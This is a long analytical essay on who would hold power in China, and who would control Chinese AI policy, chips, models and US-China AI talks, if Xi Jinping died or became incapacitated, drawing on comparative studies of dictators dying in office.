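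Zhang Shengmin's importance would then depend on how many of the commanders he had chosen. UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo* cites the Japan Times' view that he may play a key role in vetting candidates for senior posts. If he does, many commanders will owe him their jobs by the end of 2027, and he will know what is in their files. The Taiwanese analyst Chieh Chung thinks Xi is wary of Zhang's personal influence, and points out in World Journal's *整理包／五中全會公布鍘34人 多個數據揭習近平集權* (2026) that one of Zhang's former subordinates did not get a seat on the commission.

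### The contenders and the generation behind them

Among Xi's six colleagues on the Standing Committee, only Ding Xuexiang will still be under the customary retirement age of 68 in 2027.

| Name and job | Age at end of 2027 | Main asset | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Qiang, premier | 68 | Runs the ministries; has allies from Zhejiang | Little control over Party personnel or security |
| Zhao Leji, head of the legislature | 70 | Used to run the discipline inspectors; could constrain an acting president | Commands neither ministries nor troops |
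| Wang Huning, chief ideologue | 72 | Knows the Party's doctrine and its recent leaders better than anyone | Has never governed a province |
| Cai Qi, head of the General Office | 72 | Controls information and has a hand in the leaders' security | Owes his position to Xi |
| Ding Xuexiang, vice-premier | 65 | Young enough to serve another term; ran the General Office before Cai | Has never governed a province |
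| Li Xi, head of discipline inspection | 71 | Has access to investigators' files on other officials | Has made enemies through the purges |

None of the six sits on the military commission, so every one of them would have to win over the army after taking office.

The age limit matters most for a planned handover. World Journal relays a Foreign Policy analysis that describes Li Qiang and Cai as assistants rather than heirs, because they are too old and because Xi has split the government and the Party machinery between them so that neither becomes too strong. In an emergency before the congress, that split would make them the two most powerful men in the leadership. Their age might even help, since rivals could accept a man of 70 in the hope of replacing him soon. Li is the obvious compromise because he ranks second. Cai seems likelier to arrange the outcome than to get the job, but that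 is only a guess, because the men's real relations are secret.

Ding's chances improve after 2027 if he keeps his seat, because some or all of the others will probably retire. He learned how the centre works during his years at the General Office, but he has not had a large organisation of his own where he could promote followers. He worked under Xi in Shanghai and belongs to neither of the groups that Thomas describes. That could make him acceptable to both, or leave him with too few supporters in either.

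An outsider could also succeed Xi. Observers once saw Hu Chunhua as a likely successor, but he lost his Politburo seat in 2022. He is still on the Central Committee, and he appeared in state television's footage of the October plenum. Officials who wanted to move away from Xi's policies might find him useful. He would first have to be elected to the Standing Committee, probably over the objections of its current members.

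The next generation is in a much weaker position for now. Deng Yuwen, in an article reproduced by Fakti, expects Xi to build a pool of officials born between 1967 and 1975 and to test the most promising in difficult posts in places such as Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang. The most discussed is Zhu Zhongming, born in 1972, who became acting mayor of Shanghai in September. He attended the October plenum only as an observer, so he would have no vote in an emergency. The investigation of Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary, could open that job to Zhu or draw Zhu into the case.

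The plenum promoted Liu Jie, the 56-year-old governor of Zhejiang, and Lu Dongliang, the governor of Shanxi, to full membership of the Central Committee ahead of others. The Diplomat's analysis treats this as a probable sign of patronage. World Journal also names Liu Xiaotao, the governor of Jiangsu, and Yin Yong, the mayor of Beijing. None of these men is on the Politburo or has run a central institution comparable to those their elders control. Officials of this generation hold only about 8 percent of Central Committee seats.

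Early promotion doesn't protect them either. Li Yunze was the first official born in the 1970s to reach full ministerial rank, and the plenum confirmed that he had lost his Party posts.

Who chooses Xi's successor would therefore depend heavily on when he dies. Nearly two-thirds of the current Central Committee will reach retirement age by the 2027 congress. If a vacancy arose before then, the choice would fall to the officials picked in 2022 who had not been purged. By 2029, it would fall to a committee chosen after those purges, in which younger governors might hold enough votes to influence the choice, even if none of them was yet a candidate.

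### If Xi is alive but cannot rule

The rules are much less clear if Xi survives a stroke but can't rule than if he dies, because death leaves an obvious vacancy. The constitution lets the president entrust his powers to the vice-president, but he couldn't do that if he were unable to communicate. Article 84 applies when the presidency is "vacant", but McGregor and Blanchette note that nobody has settled whether a long illness counts. They found no published procedure for the Party leadership or the military chair. Nobody outside the leadership knows which doctors would examine Xi, who would judge their findings, or how long his colleagues would have to wait.

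The Central Committee could elect a new general secretary without deciding whether Xi was medically unfit to rule, much as it replaced Zhao Ziyang in 1989. But Deng Xiaoping backed that decision. While Xi was alive and still general secretary, he would still have the right to convene the Politburo, and a meeting called without him would look like a coup. He might also recover and punish everyone who had attended.

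Nye illustrates the problem with a story about Mao's premier, Zhou Enlai. When Mao came round after collapsing one morning, Zhou hurried to assure him that he was still in full command. The story may be embellished, but an official today would have reason to fear proposing an incapacity procedure, because it would suggest to Xi that he might soon need one.

Xi also has a reason not to want a procedure for replacing an incapacitated leader, because rivals could use it against a healthy one. The men who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 announced on the radio that he was too ill to carry out his duties.

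Without a procedure for transferring power, the people who control access to Xi could govern in his name. He already exercises much of his authority in writing. Ajirotutu and colleagues noted in 2025 that he was convening some of the central commissions less often, or sending written instructions instead of attending. A ministry that received an instruction under Xi's name would have no good way to check that he had written it, and asking would be dangerous. Xi's office, guards, doctors and family would have to agree on what to tell everyone else, but they are a small group.

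Cai would have both the means and the motive to help hide Xi's condition. In 2021 McGregor and Blanchette cited him as a leader who owed his position to Xi and would be vulnerable without him. They compared such people to Mao's widow and Hua Guofeng, who had no power base of their own. Concealment would give Cai time to build one. But if his rivals found out, they would have a devastating accusation to use against him, and control of the discipline inspectors and the personnel files would then matter a great deal.

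Aides probably couldn't hide complete incapacity for more than a few months, because Xi opens plenums and receives foreign leaders on camera. Even a two-week absence in 2012 set off rumours around the world. Gradual decline could stay hidden for years. Xi might still be able to walk on to a stage and read a speech when he could no longer weigh a complicated choice, and his aides could then steer him just by choosing which papers he saw, perhaps without thinking of it as deception. A foreign government proposing limits on AI might never know whether he had understood its offer.

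### What would show which path is likelier

The best evidence for an orderly handover would be a written rule, such as a charter amendment at the 2027 congress that created a deputy leader or specified who convenes the Politburo when the general secretary can't. Either would fill the most obvious gap in the rules. The choice of vice-president in spring 2028 will also be informative. A vice-president who also sat on the Standing Committee could take over the state and the Party together, whereas another retired colleague like Han would suggest that Xi had made no plan for a sudden exit.

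If Cai retires and his replacement at the General Office also runs the Secretariat and the leaders' security, as Cai does, that person could largely control access to a sick Xi and might rule in his name. Dividing those jobs among officials from different networks would make it harder to conceal Xi's condition, but it would also make those officials more likely to react differently to his death.

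The backgrounds and patrons of new Central Military Commission members matter more than their number. Appointing several experienced commanders with no common patron would make it harder for one general to decide who succeeds Xi. If Zhang Shengmin stayed on with a commission full of men he had vetted, contenders would need his support. If the commission were still nearly empty in 2028, that would mean Xi trusted hardly anybody, and that nobody could promise a successor the army's obedience.

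Ajirotutu and colleagues expect signs of a power struggle to appear last in the propaganda system, because Xi's control is strongest there. A sustained drop in his prominence in the People's Daily would therefore be late but strong evidence that a struggle had begun. If written instructions and front-page praise continued after Xi stopped chairing meetings in person, that would suggest others were ruling in his name.

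A missed summit would be easier to dismiss than a year without a plenum, which would break the Party's charter, or a plenum at which someone other than Xi gave the Politburo's report without explanation.

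## Who controls Chinese AI and who would inherit that control

Party bodies, ministries and companies each control part of Chinese AI, such as the chips, the money, the permission to release a model, or the models themselves. Xi can overrule all of them. A new general secretary would expect to do the same but would need time to build that authority. If Xi died suddenly, the people who run these organizations would have to act for weeks or months without a leader who could overrule them. Some would be little affected, because they seldom need Xi's approval.

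### How Xi's wishes become policy

Xi has devoted at least two of the Politburo's study sessions to AI. At the first, in October 2018, he called AI a strategic lever in the global technology competition, according to Johnson. The second was on 25 April 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that many people abroad took as proof that China could compete with the best American developers. Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". He wanted chips and software that foreigners could not cut off, and systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

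Ministries then turned the speech into policy. In June 2025 the industry ministry met to study Xi's instructions and ordered its units to deploy large models in key industries. In August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "AI+" plan, which calls for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China should have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society". The plan gives no method for measuring the percentages, which will make it easy for officials to report success.

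On 9 October 2026 the Party and the cabinet issued joint guidelines on advanced industries that require monitoring, risk-warning and emergency-response systems for AI, according to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech investment bubbles, keep AI risks under check* (2026). Xi had asked for the same three systems eighteen months earlier. He probably didn't have to push for them at every stage. If he died, such work would continue for a year or more because officials would still have targets to meet.

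The Central Science and Technology Commission is supposed to coordinate all this. The Party created it in March 2023 to oversee the drive for technological self-reliance. The South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology* reported that outsiders did not know who led it until Ding addressed a national conference as its head in 2024. The newspaper took the appointment as a sign that Xi was delegating more. Ding was still the commission's director in January 2026, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026).

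Ding has a technical background, which is unusual in the current leadership. He studied forge pressing and spent 17 years at a materials research institute in Shanghai, according to the South China Morning Post. If Victor Shih is right that Ding is in charge of AI and that Xi may not follow the details, Ding and his staff probably shape AI policy more than Xi does on most days. But their influence depends on Xi accepting their advice. The commission works through the science ministry and commands no police or troops, so Ding would lose much of his influence if Xi died and other leaders stopped listening to him.

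In June 2025 the Politburo reviewed regulations under which the Party's central commissions should plan and supervise major work without taking over the ministries' jobs. Some foreign observers thought Xi was preparing to delegate, and others thought he was tightening a system he had built. The wording fits both readings. Written rules should help the commissions outlive Xi, but the official summary doesn't cover who takes over if a chairman dies. Xi chairs the commissions for cyberspace, national security and foreign affairs, and all three have some say over AI.

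### The levers and who holds them

The table gives the date of the latest evidence that each person held the job, because an investigation can remove an official overnight.

| Lever | Body in charge | Head | Dependence on Xi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall direction | Central Science and Technology Commission | Ding Xuexiang (January 2026) | High: Ding's authority comes from him |
| State data centres | State-assets commission, which supervises the big state firms | Zhang Yuzhuo (February 2026) | Low |
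| Chips | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Li Lecheng (2025) | Low, except for purchases from America |
| State investment | National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry | Zheng Shanjie (2025) | Low |
| Permission to offer a model to the public | Cyberspace Administration of China | Zhuang Rongwen (2025) | Low, though Xi chairs the Party commission above it |
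| Talent | Ministry of Science and Technology | Yin Hejun (2025) | Low |
| Surveillance and espionage | Ministries of public security and state security | Wang Xiaohong and Chen Yixin (2025) | High |
| Military use | Central Military Commission | Xi, with Zhang Shengmin (November 2026) | Almost total |
| The models | Companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Huawei | Their founders and executives | Very low from day to day |

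Computing power has the most owners. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, while state telecoms companies and private firms such as Alibaba run the data centres. Zhang Yuzhuo told the central state firms in February to be key providers of computing for AI, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026). The cyberspace authorities also have influence. In 2025 they summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in one of its chips and reportedly told large Chinese companies to stop buying another.

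Part of China's chip shortage is its own choice. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence, but they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own supply, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi's successor could tell companies to buy as many as Washington would license. He could not lift the American limits on better chips, or the 16 November restrictions on chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

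The state provides less of the money for frontier models than its announcements suggest. The planning ministry announced a guidance fund of 1 trillion yuan in March 2025, according to The Wire China. The fund covers several industries and should last 20 years, so it averages about 50 billion yuan a year, some of which must come from local governments and private investors. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about 127 billion a year. A new leader could cut off state funding without ending Alibaba's investment, although he could easily intimidate the company into ending it.

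Licensing is strict but narrow. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators check, among other things, how the model answers political questions. The rules exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a model and use it internally without a licence, which is the activity AI forecasters worry about most.

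Ministries fund university places and bring scientists home, but companies do most of the hiring of AI talent. The security services matter more in a crisis because they can stop researchers from leaving the country. In 2025 journalists reported that DeepSeek had restricted travel by some of its staff.

Military use of AI depends on Xi more than anything else in the table does. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit on 19 November that Xi and Trump had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. The two governments did not put this in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in the same report that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies. Chinese officers therefore have a professional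 reason to take humans out of some decisions. If Xi ordered them not to, the order would lose much of its force when he died unless someone had written it down.

Chinese AI companies control their models, at least in the sense that their engineers have the files and know how to run them. Beijing has several ways to press the companies, including Party committees inside the firms, small state shareholdings with special rights in some subsidiaries, and a 2017 law that obliges organisations to assist intelligence work. But it does not run the companies, and it cannot recall the many models they have published for anyone to download.

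### Whether Beijing is trying to build AGI

A struggle over Chinese AI would be more dangerous if the state were concentrating its resources on AGI, because there would be one obvious thing to capture. Johnson thinks AGI is a central goal, and traces it to a 2017 plan that listed theories and models of general AI among its research aims. In 2020 the Beijing city government and central ministries backed a new institute for general AI under Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. Beijing adopted measures in 2023 to explore new routes to AGI, Anhui province offered subsidies to the winners of an AGI competition, and Shanghai began an AGI programme in April 2025. Johnson thinks the AI+ plan turned these local efforts into national policy.

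Johnson acknowledges that most commentators think the AI+ plan is mainly about spreading AI through the rest of the economy. He replies that Beijing is pursuing both this and frontier research, and that each supports the other. Widespread use brings in money and political support, while frontier research gives China abilities that foreigners can't withhold. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes his view hard to test, since evidence of either aim would fit it.

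The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is also ambiguous. It can equally mean general-purpose AI, a label that would fit an ordinary chatbot. Johnson admits that Xi did not use the term in 2018. The industry ministry's meeting in June 2025, which Johnson treats as a turning point, discussed "general large models" as opposed to models for particular industries. The headline targets in the AI+ plan are for how widely people use AI, not for how capable it should be.

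More recent evidence is mixed. China's five-year plan to 2030 promises "extraordinary measures" for AI and other frontier technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The October guidelines promise support for "original and disruptive" innovation, but they also tell officials to put the real economy first and threaten to punish those responsible for large losses from blind investment. At a government briefing, officials said that over 30 percent of large industrial firms were using AI. They also listed advanced chips, basic algorithms and "world models" (AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will behave) as research priorities, according to Pogled.info's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*.

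The chip orders are better evidence than any of these documents. A government that expected AGI by 2029 and badly wanted to build it first would probably buy every H200 it could, even if that hurt Huawei's sales. Beijing seems to prefer a secure chip supply later to faster progress now. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Beijing may distrust American chips, and smuggled or rented ones may be filling some of the gap. But it fits Shih's picture of a cautious Xi.

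Beijing probably wants AGI, pays for research that might lead to it, and doesn't expect it soon. Some Chinese companies are in more of a hurry. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. If a breakthrough comes suddenly, a company will probably be the first to know about it, and senior officials may take some time to understand what the company has developed.

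### Who speaks to Washington

The American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They first discussed it as part of their trade negotiations on 20 September 2026, in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American one, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "AI", and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

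The United States and China set the next round of their AI talks for 27 November, with He and Bessent again in charge and officials preparing for it through the trade talks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said beforehand that the two sides would share methods for testing AI and create a direct way to warn each other of serious incidents. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, said in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the talks should settle a shared definition of major risk and rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't.

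The incident channel will need people on duty and clear instructions for them. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly, ten days before the planned talks, who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. China has partly done this: since November 2025, companies there have had to report major cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

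He Lifeng negotiates with Washington about AI, but he doesn't run Chinese AI policy. His main responsibilities are trade and finance, and Ding is responsible for technology. Other officials also speak for China on AI. Premier Li Qiang called for human control of intelligent machines at an internet conference in November, according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026). Three days after the Washington visit ended, a foreign ministry spokesman said China would continue the exchanges through what he called an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

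Only Xi can ensure that Ding's commission does what He promises. Xi also spends more time on AI than he used to. Li opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 and 2025, but in July 2026 Xi went himself. *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) interprets this as a sign that Beijing now treats AI as a pillar of its geopolitical strategy.

### If Xi died in spring 2029

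Suppose a Chinese company starts training its most capable model yet in January 2029 and expects to finish in five months. It trains the model on Huawei chips in an Inner Mongolian data centre owned by a state telecoms company. A state fund has paid part of the cost, and the army has asked for its own version. In April, Xi has a heart attack and dies.

At the average death rates used earlier, Xi has about a 1.5 percent chance of dying in any given five-month period of 2029. But several Chinese companies train large models, often at the same time, so if he does die that year, at least one important run will very probably be under way.

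Many of today's officials will have left by then, because the 2027 congress will choose a new Politburo and the legislature will approve a new government in spring 2028. He Lifeng will be 74. Li Lecheng, at 64, is one of the few people in the table who could easily still be in the same job, and Ding, at 66, may have been promoted. Turnover will probably be lowest among the companies' founders. Founders like DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who will turn 44 that year, could know far more about the run than the officials who supervise it.

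The company's engineers or the data centre's managers could physically stop the training run in minutes. Legal authority to stop it would be harder to find because training doesn't require a licence. But Chinese regulators often summon executives and tell them what to do without relying on a licence. In November 2020 they halted the share offering of Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. The head of the Central Science and Technology Commission could also give the order in the name of the Central Committee.

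But an official who halted a flagship project during the mourning period would have to justify it to a leader who had not been chosen yet. He could let it continue without explanation, since Xi had supported it. The run would therefore probably finish on schedule. The main exception would be if the model did something frightening, such as breaking into outside computer systems. The company would report this to the cyberspace authorities, who would normally pass a grave matter up to the general secretary. With no general secretary, they might report it to the premier, the head of the General Office or the minister of state security, and each of them might tell only his allies.

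Expanding the run would be much harder. The planning ministry might have to find the money, the state telecoms company might have to provide the data centres, and rival firms might have to give up chips. Under the October 2026 guidelines, officials could also be held personally responsible for a large loss. Few would take that risk without support from a Standing Committee member, who would be preoccupied with other matters. Expansion becomes more likely once a new leader feels secure and wants an early achievement, or wants to reward the industries that supported him.

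The security ministries could easily seize the model because they have broad powers under the laws on espionage and state secrets. Shih also expects the Party to have people inside every important company. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one portable drive. Even an unfinished copy would be useful, but whoever took it would need thousands of chips to use it at scale and the company's engineers to improve it.

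Quiet copying of a model is more likely than an armed raid to seize it. The state security ministry might keep a copy as a precaution, and the army already expects its own version. The new leader could then find that three or four organisations had the same model, and he would have to trust each one to hand over its copies or use them only as he wished. He could appoint new heads within months but never be certain he had found every copy.

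The hardest decisions would come when training finished and someone had to choose whether to release the model, give it to the army, or use it inside the company to speed up research on the next one. A public release would go through the usual review by the cyberspace regulators, and a transfer to the army would need approval from someone with authority over the army. Internal use would need no licence, so if nobody in Beijing was paying attention, an executive in Hangzhou, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, might make the most important decision about Chinese AI that spring.

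Whoever had inherited He's role in the trade talks would formally speak for China. That official could pass on a warning, and probably receive one, if the channel had technical staff with standing orders. But he couldn't promise anything new about the training run until the contenders had agreed on a leader, and he might not know much about it. The foreign ministry would keep issuing statements. The vice-president, who would have become president, could take a call from the White House but would have no power to act on it.

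Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would be no problems "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so in this case the US president would also be new, three months into the job and trying to find out whom to call. American negotiators could reduce the danger now by asking for named deputies on both sides and a rule letting technical staff send warnings without permission from the top.

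### What would settle the matter

The clearest evidence about who would inherit control of Chinese AI would be a single national project with a named head. The Party did this in 1962, when it put the nuclear weapons programme under a special commission led by the premier, Zhou Enlai. Ding visited a memorial to that programme in May 2026 and encouraged leading technology companies to make original breakthroughs, according to China's State Council (2026), but officials often visit memorials, so this is weak evidence of a new project. Signs of a real one would be the state taking chips from Alibaba and ByteDance to pool them, moving researchers between companies, and publishing much less about the results.

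If such a project existed and its head reported only to Xi, that person would become either very powerful or very vulnerable when Xi died. A head who reported to a commission with several Standing Committee members would be harder for any one contender to capture. The project's existence would also settle most of the argument about whether Beijing is pursuing AGI, since it wouldn't need such a project to deploy chatbots in factories.

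If there is no national project, the next sign of who controls Chinese AI will be who runs the Central Science and Technology Commission after the 2027 congress. If Xi took it over himself, Chinese AI policy would depend on him much more than it does now. If Ding kept it and also became premier, he would control both the commission and the ministries that carry out its decisions. Appointing an obscure minister would suggest that the leadership was leaving AI to the companies and ministries.

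A law requiring permission to train very large models would also partly settle who controls Chinese AI, because one regulator would then have the legal power to stop a training run. A sudden surge in Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 chips would be evidence that Beijing had decided to develop AI faster.

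## What happened when comparable leaders died in office

When a dictator dies of natural causes in office, his regime usually survives, but his policies and his choice of successor are less likely to last. The evidence on regimes comes from dozens of deaths, while the evidence on policies and successors comes from a few well-documented ones. Whether policies and succession plans last matters more for Chinese AI, because the Party could keep power under a new leader and still reverse anything Xi had decided.

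### How often the regime survives

The standard evidence is *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016), a study of all 79 autocratic leaders who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. It argues that most changes of leader create openings for regime change but that death in office does not. According to the same researchers' summary in Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, the same group, governing by the same rules, was still in power a year later in 87 percent of cases and five years later in 76 percent. After other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43 and 32 percent.

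About ten of the 79 regimes therefore fell within a year. Based on the paper's percentages, seven of those gave way to a new dictatorship and three to democracy. Coups were also rare, occurring in the same year as 6 percent of leaders' deaths in office, compared with 32 percent of other departures.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute this to the officials left behind. A coup or revolt happens because powerful people or crowds have already turned against the regime. When a leader dies naturally, the remaining officials had chosen to support the leader until that day and would lose their privileges if the system collapsed, so they have good reason to agree on a successor quickly. Leaders who died in office had also ruled for an average of 16 years, against seven for other leaders, which gave them time to build a durable regime.

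A leader's death doesn't itself make a regime stable. The regimes in the sample were more stable to begin with, or their leaders wouldn't have stayed in power until they died. Xi's China looks like them today, but it would look less like them if he died during a depression or after losing a war.

The exact percentages are uncertain. An earlier article by the same pair, which Madan's *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy* reproduces, reports that the regime persisted in 92 percent of cases. It also counts 79 deaths, though over a period ending two years later, and neither version explains the difference. Either way, only six to ten regimes fell soon after the leader's death, too few to support fine distinctions between types of regime.

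*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) later examined 181 non-monarch leaders who ruled between 1992 and 2019. Among personalist leaders aged 65 or over who had ruled for at least 20 years, half died in office, and democracy followed only 8 percent of exits of any kind. Xi will reach 20 years in November 2032. Among all leaders who ruled for at least 20 years, personalist or not, the regime survived the following year in 45 percent of cases. This is far below the 87 percent for deaths in office because it includes leaders driven out by protests or wars.

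The 2022 article also cites Milan Svolik's finding that the longer a leader rules, the less likely his inner circle is to remove him. Coups ended the rule of only 10 percent of the long-serving leaders in the newer sample. This mildly supports the low risk of removal assumed in the survival estimate for Xi.

### Whether China counts as personalist

According to Good Authority, 22 percent of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6 percent of institutionalised ones. If both figures describe the first year, they are consistent with about seven collapses among 32 personalised regimes and three among 47 institutionalised ones. With so few cases, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about 8 percent of the time even if both types were equally likely to collapse.

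It is unclear which group China belongs in. The publisher's description of Svolik (2012) lists contemporary China as a dictatorship where changes of leader are "regular and institutionalized". The book went online in November 2012, the month Xi took over. In March 2018, after the legislature removed the presidential term limit, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright asked in Good Authority whether Xi had become China's strongman. The answer in the headline was "Not quite", which is much harder to defend now.

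Still, the personalised regimes in the 22 percent figure are those without a strong party or military, and China has both. A ruling party helps after a leader's death because its senior members already know one another's rank, have somewhere to negotiate, and want to preserve the organisation that employs them. The earlier article by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz gives Syria in 2000 and Ethiopia in 2012 as examples of highly personalised rule in which the party kept the regime in power after the leader died.

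Xi's closest comparisons are other personal rulers of communist parties. At least 18 communist leaders died in office of apparently natural causes between 1945 and 2011, from Georgi Dimitrov in Bulgaria to Kim Jong-il in North Korea. In every case the party was still in power five years later. Several of the 18 ran Soviet satellites, where Moscow would have stepped in to keep the party in power, so they aren't independent evidence. The Soviet, Yugoslav and Albanian parties lost power within ten years of a leader's death. Even so, it seems reasonable to put the chance that the Communist Party still rules China at 95 percent one year after Xi dies and about 90 percent after five years.

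### Whether a succession rule helps

Some political scientists think a clear succession rule makes a change of leader safer. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, finds that African autocracies whose constitutions name the vice-president as successor are more likely to have peaceful transitions. She argues that a vice-president controls money and appointments, which deters rivals from challenging the procedure. Her *Constraining Dictatorship* contrasts Tanzania, where the vice-presidency was a stable post and a clear route to the top, with Guinea under Sékou Touré, who faced few constraints. The army seized power eight days after Touré died in March 1984, whereas Tanzania's vice-president took the oath within two days of President John Magufuli's death in March 2021.

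Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, thinks this may get the cause backwards. He used a machine-learning model to estimate coup risk in 103 countries and found that autocracies were less likely to have a vice-president when the risk was high. If only secure rulers can safely name a successor, their security may explain the peaceful transitions. His objection is serious because his sample is global while Meng's is African, but it doesn't rule out that the rule also does some good.

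*Institutions as Insurance*, an online paper with no sign of peer review, reports that among 59 leader deaths, successors lost office irregularly in 6.7 percent of cases where succession was institutionalised and 44.8 percent where it wasn't. Those percentages are consistent with 2 of 30 cases and 13 of 29. The sample seems to include democracies, so part of the gap may come from differences between elected and unelected governments.

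The dispute matters little for China because its vice-president would inherit only the presidency. Meng herself thinks naming a successor without a power base doesn't work.

### Whether policy changes

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken asked a different question, whether individual leaders make any difference to their countries. Leaders often lose office when the economy is doing badly, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate a leader's effect. Jones and Olken therefore looked only at leaders who died in office of illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy.

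Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* compares growth over several years before and after 57 leaders died in office. Growth rates varied 31 percent more across those deaths than they normally would. The effect was strongest in autocracies, where fewer people can restrain the leader. The clearest policy change was in monetary policy.

*National Leadership and Economic Growth*, a short review of this method, uses China's growth path as its example. China grew much faster after 1976, but one country's history can't separate the effect of Mao's death from everything else that changed. *Leader Value Added* also points out that little can be inferred from the result about any particular leader. Growth can go up or down after a death, and the study doesn't cover technology policy. It does show that the person in charge matters in an autocracy, which counts against the view that the Party would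 handle AI the same way under anyone.

These results don't conflict with those of Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, who measured whether the ruling group survived. Uzbekistan illustrates the difference. Two months after President Islam Karimov died in September 2016, their summary in Good Authority called his passing "remarkably unremarkable". The only oddity they noted was that power had gone to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, although the constitution gave it to the chairman of the Senate. By January 2018 Mirziyoyev had floated the currency and dismissed the security chief who had served Karimov for more than two decades, but the data recorded no change of regime.

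Tanzania changed even faster. Magufuli had played down COVID-19 and discouraged vaccines, but within five months of his death his successor, Samia Suluhu Hassan, was vaccinated in public. Successors don't always manage to change policy, though. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that Bashar al-Assad began with political reforms in Syria, but that powerful figures from his father's regime blocked them.

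### Vietnam in 2024 and Iran in 2026

Two recent deaths are especially relevant to China. One was in Vietnam, which has the more similar political system of the two countries. Nguyen Phu Trong, the Communist Party's general secretary, died on 19 July 2024 at the age of 80, and fifteen days later the Central Committee elected To Lam to replace him. Lam had become president in May. Before that he ran the police ministry, whose corruption investigations had helped to bring down two presidents and the head of the legislature. Many observers had considered one of those presidents, Vo Van Thuong, to be Trong's protégé.

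The Vietnamese Party remained largely stable, but Lam moved quickly away from his predecessor's priorities. He cut the number of ministries, merged 63 provinces and cities into 34, and gave private business a much larger official role. Vietnam's leaders have shared power more than China's do, so the quick vote there is weaker evidence about Beijing than it seems. Lam's route to power, through control of investigations, is easier to imagine in China.

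An American and Israeli attack killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader for nearly 37 years, on 28 February 2026, so the studies of natural death don't apply to his case. Jones and Olken also studied assassination attempts on world leaders between 1875 and 2004, and found that killing an autocrat produced, on average, a sustained move towards democracy (Kellogg School of Management, 2008). Iran had not made such a move by July.

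Khamenei had reportedly picked three senior clerics as possible successors. His son Mojtaba was not among them, according to Mint's *Who is Mojtaba Khamenei, son of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei?*, and Khamenei had said in 2023 that hereditary government was not Islamic. Mojtaba became supreme leader a week after the attack. The Irish Times' *What next for Iran after Ali Khamenei?* (2026) reports that analysts and officials expect institutions such as the Revolutionary Guards to play a larger role under him.

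Mojtaba then stayed out of sight. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that he didn't even send a written message to the main ceremonies of his father's funeral in July. Iran kept functioning at war for more than four months while its people didn't know where their leader was. Iranian officials could explain his absence by saying he was a target, an excuse Xi's aides would lack in peacetime, but the episode suggests that officials could rule in an absent leader's name for longer than outsiders might expect.

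### Hua Guofeng and the decisions of Mao

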